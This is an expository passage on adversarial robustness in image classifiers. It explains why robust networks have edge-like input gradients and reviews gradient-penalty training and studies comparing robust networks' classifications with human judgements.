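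The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels has one number per pixel value, so it can be displayed as an image. People often use such images to see which parts of a photograph influenced a network's answer. An ordinary network's gradient looks like noise. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodriguez-Munoz et al.) describes the gradient of a robust network as much smaller, following the edges in the photograph and often resembling the object.

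In 2023, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju proposed that robustness to off-manifold changes explains the difference. A small change δ to an image alters a network's output by about g · δ, where g is the gradient at that image. If no off-manifold change alters the output, g has no off-manifold part. It must be a combination of tangent directions, such as the ways pixels change when a lamp brightens or a face turns, so it should look like parts of the photograph.

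In the linear example, 88% of the gradient's squared length is off the manifold before adversarial training. This part consists of untrained, random weights, so a picture of the gradient would look mostly like noise. If adversarial training reduced the norm of these weights from 5.5 to 0.5 and left the others unchanged, the off-manifold share would fall to 6%.

This explanation works only if the robustness is uneven. A network that gives the same output for every image is perfectly robust in all directions, but its gradient is zero and contains no useful information. A useful network has to respond to changes along the manifold that alter the class.

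Some experiments train the gradient directly, and their results support a link between its appearance and robustness. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* describes ImageNet networks trained only on unaltered photographs, with a penalty on the size of the gradient. The best had a robust accuracy of 51.58% under changes of up to 4/255, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training, and needed 60% as much computation as adversarial training. The penalty worked much better with smooth activation functions than with piecewise linear ones such as ReLU. This makes sense because a ReLU network's gradient can be small at a photograph and jump a short distance away.

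Rodriguez-Munoz et al. also trained networks to concentrate their gradients on the edges in each photograph, without explicitly penalizing the gradients' size. The training significantly improved robustness, so readable gradients are not just a by-product of adversarial training.

But these experiments don't determine how much of a gradient lies along the manifold, because a gradient can have recognisable edges without being tangent to it. For example, Tanay and Griffin's strongly regularised linear classifiers for 3s and 7s had weights that resembled the average 3 minus the average 7. A linear classifier's weights are the gradient of its score, so this gradient is easy to recognise. Yet handwritten digits don't normally vary by adding a faint 3 and subtracting a faint 7.

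A readable gradient also does not mean that a network divides images into classes as people do, even though Salvatore and colleagues found that images the most robust networks confidently classify can look recognisable. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four robust ImageNet networks. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each of which two networks assigned to different classes. Searching through the generator's inputs kept the pictures closer to natural images than searching through pixels would. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture.

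Each network predicted people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average has to be 50%, because two networks disagree on every picture and people have to choose one of their two answers, so exactly one network is right each time. The informative results are that no network did much better than the others and that people largely agreed with one another.

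A comparison with 17 other robust networks avoids this problem, because Reznik and colleagues hadn't used them to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures still divided robust networks, so agreement on ordinary photographs is probably higher. Adversarial training fixes a network's answers close to the training photographs, but robust networks can still disagree about pictures between two classes, while most people see the same class in them.
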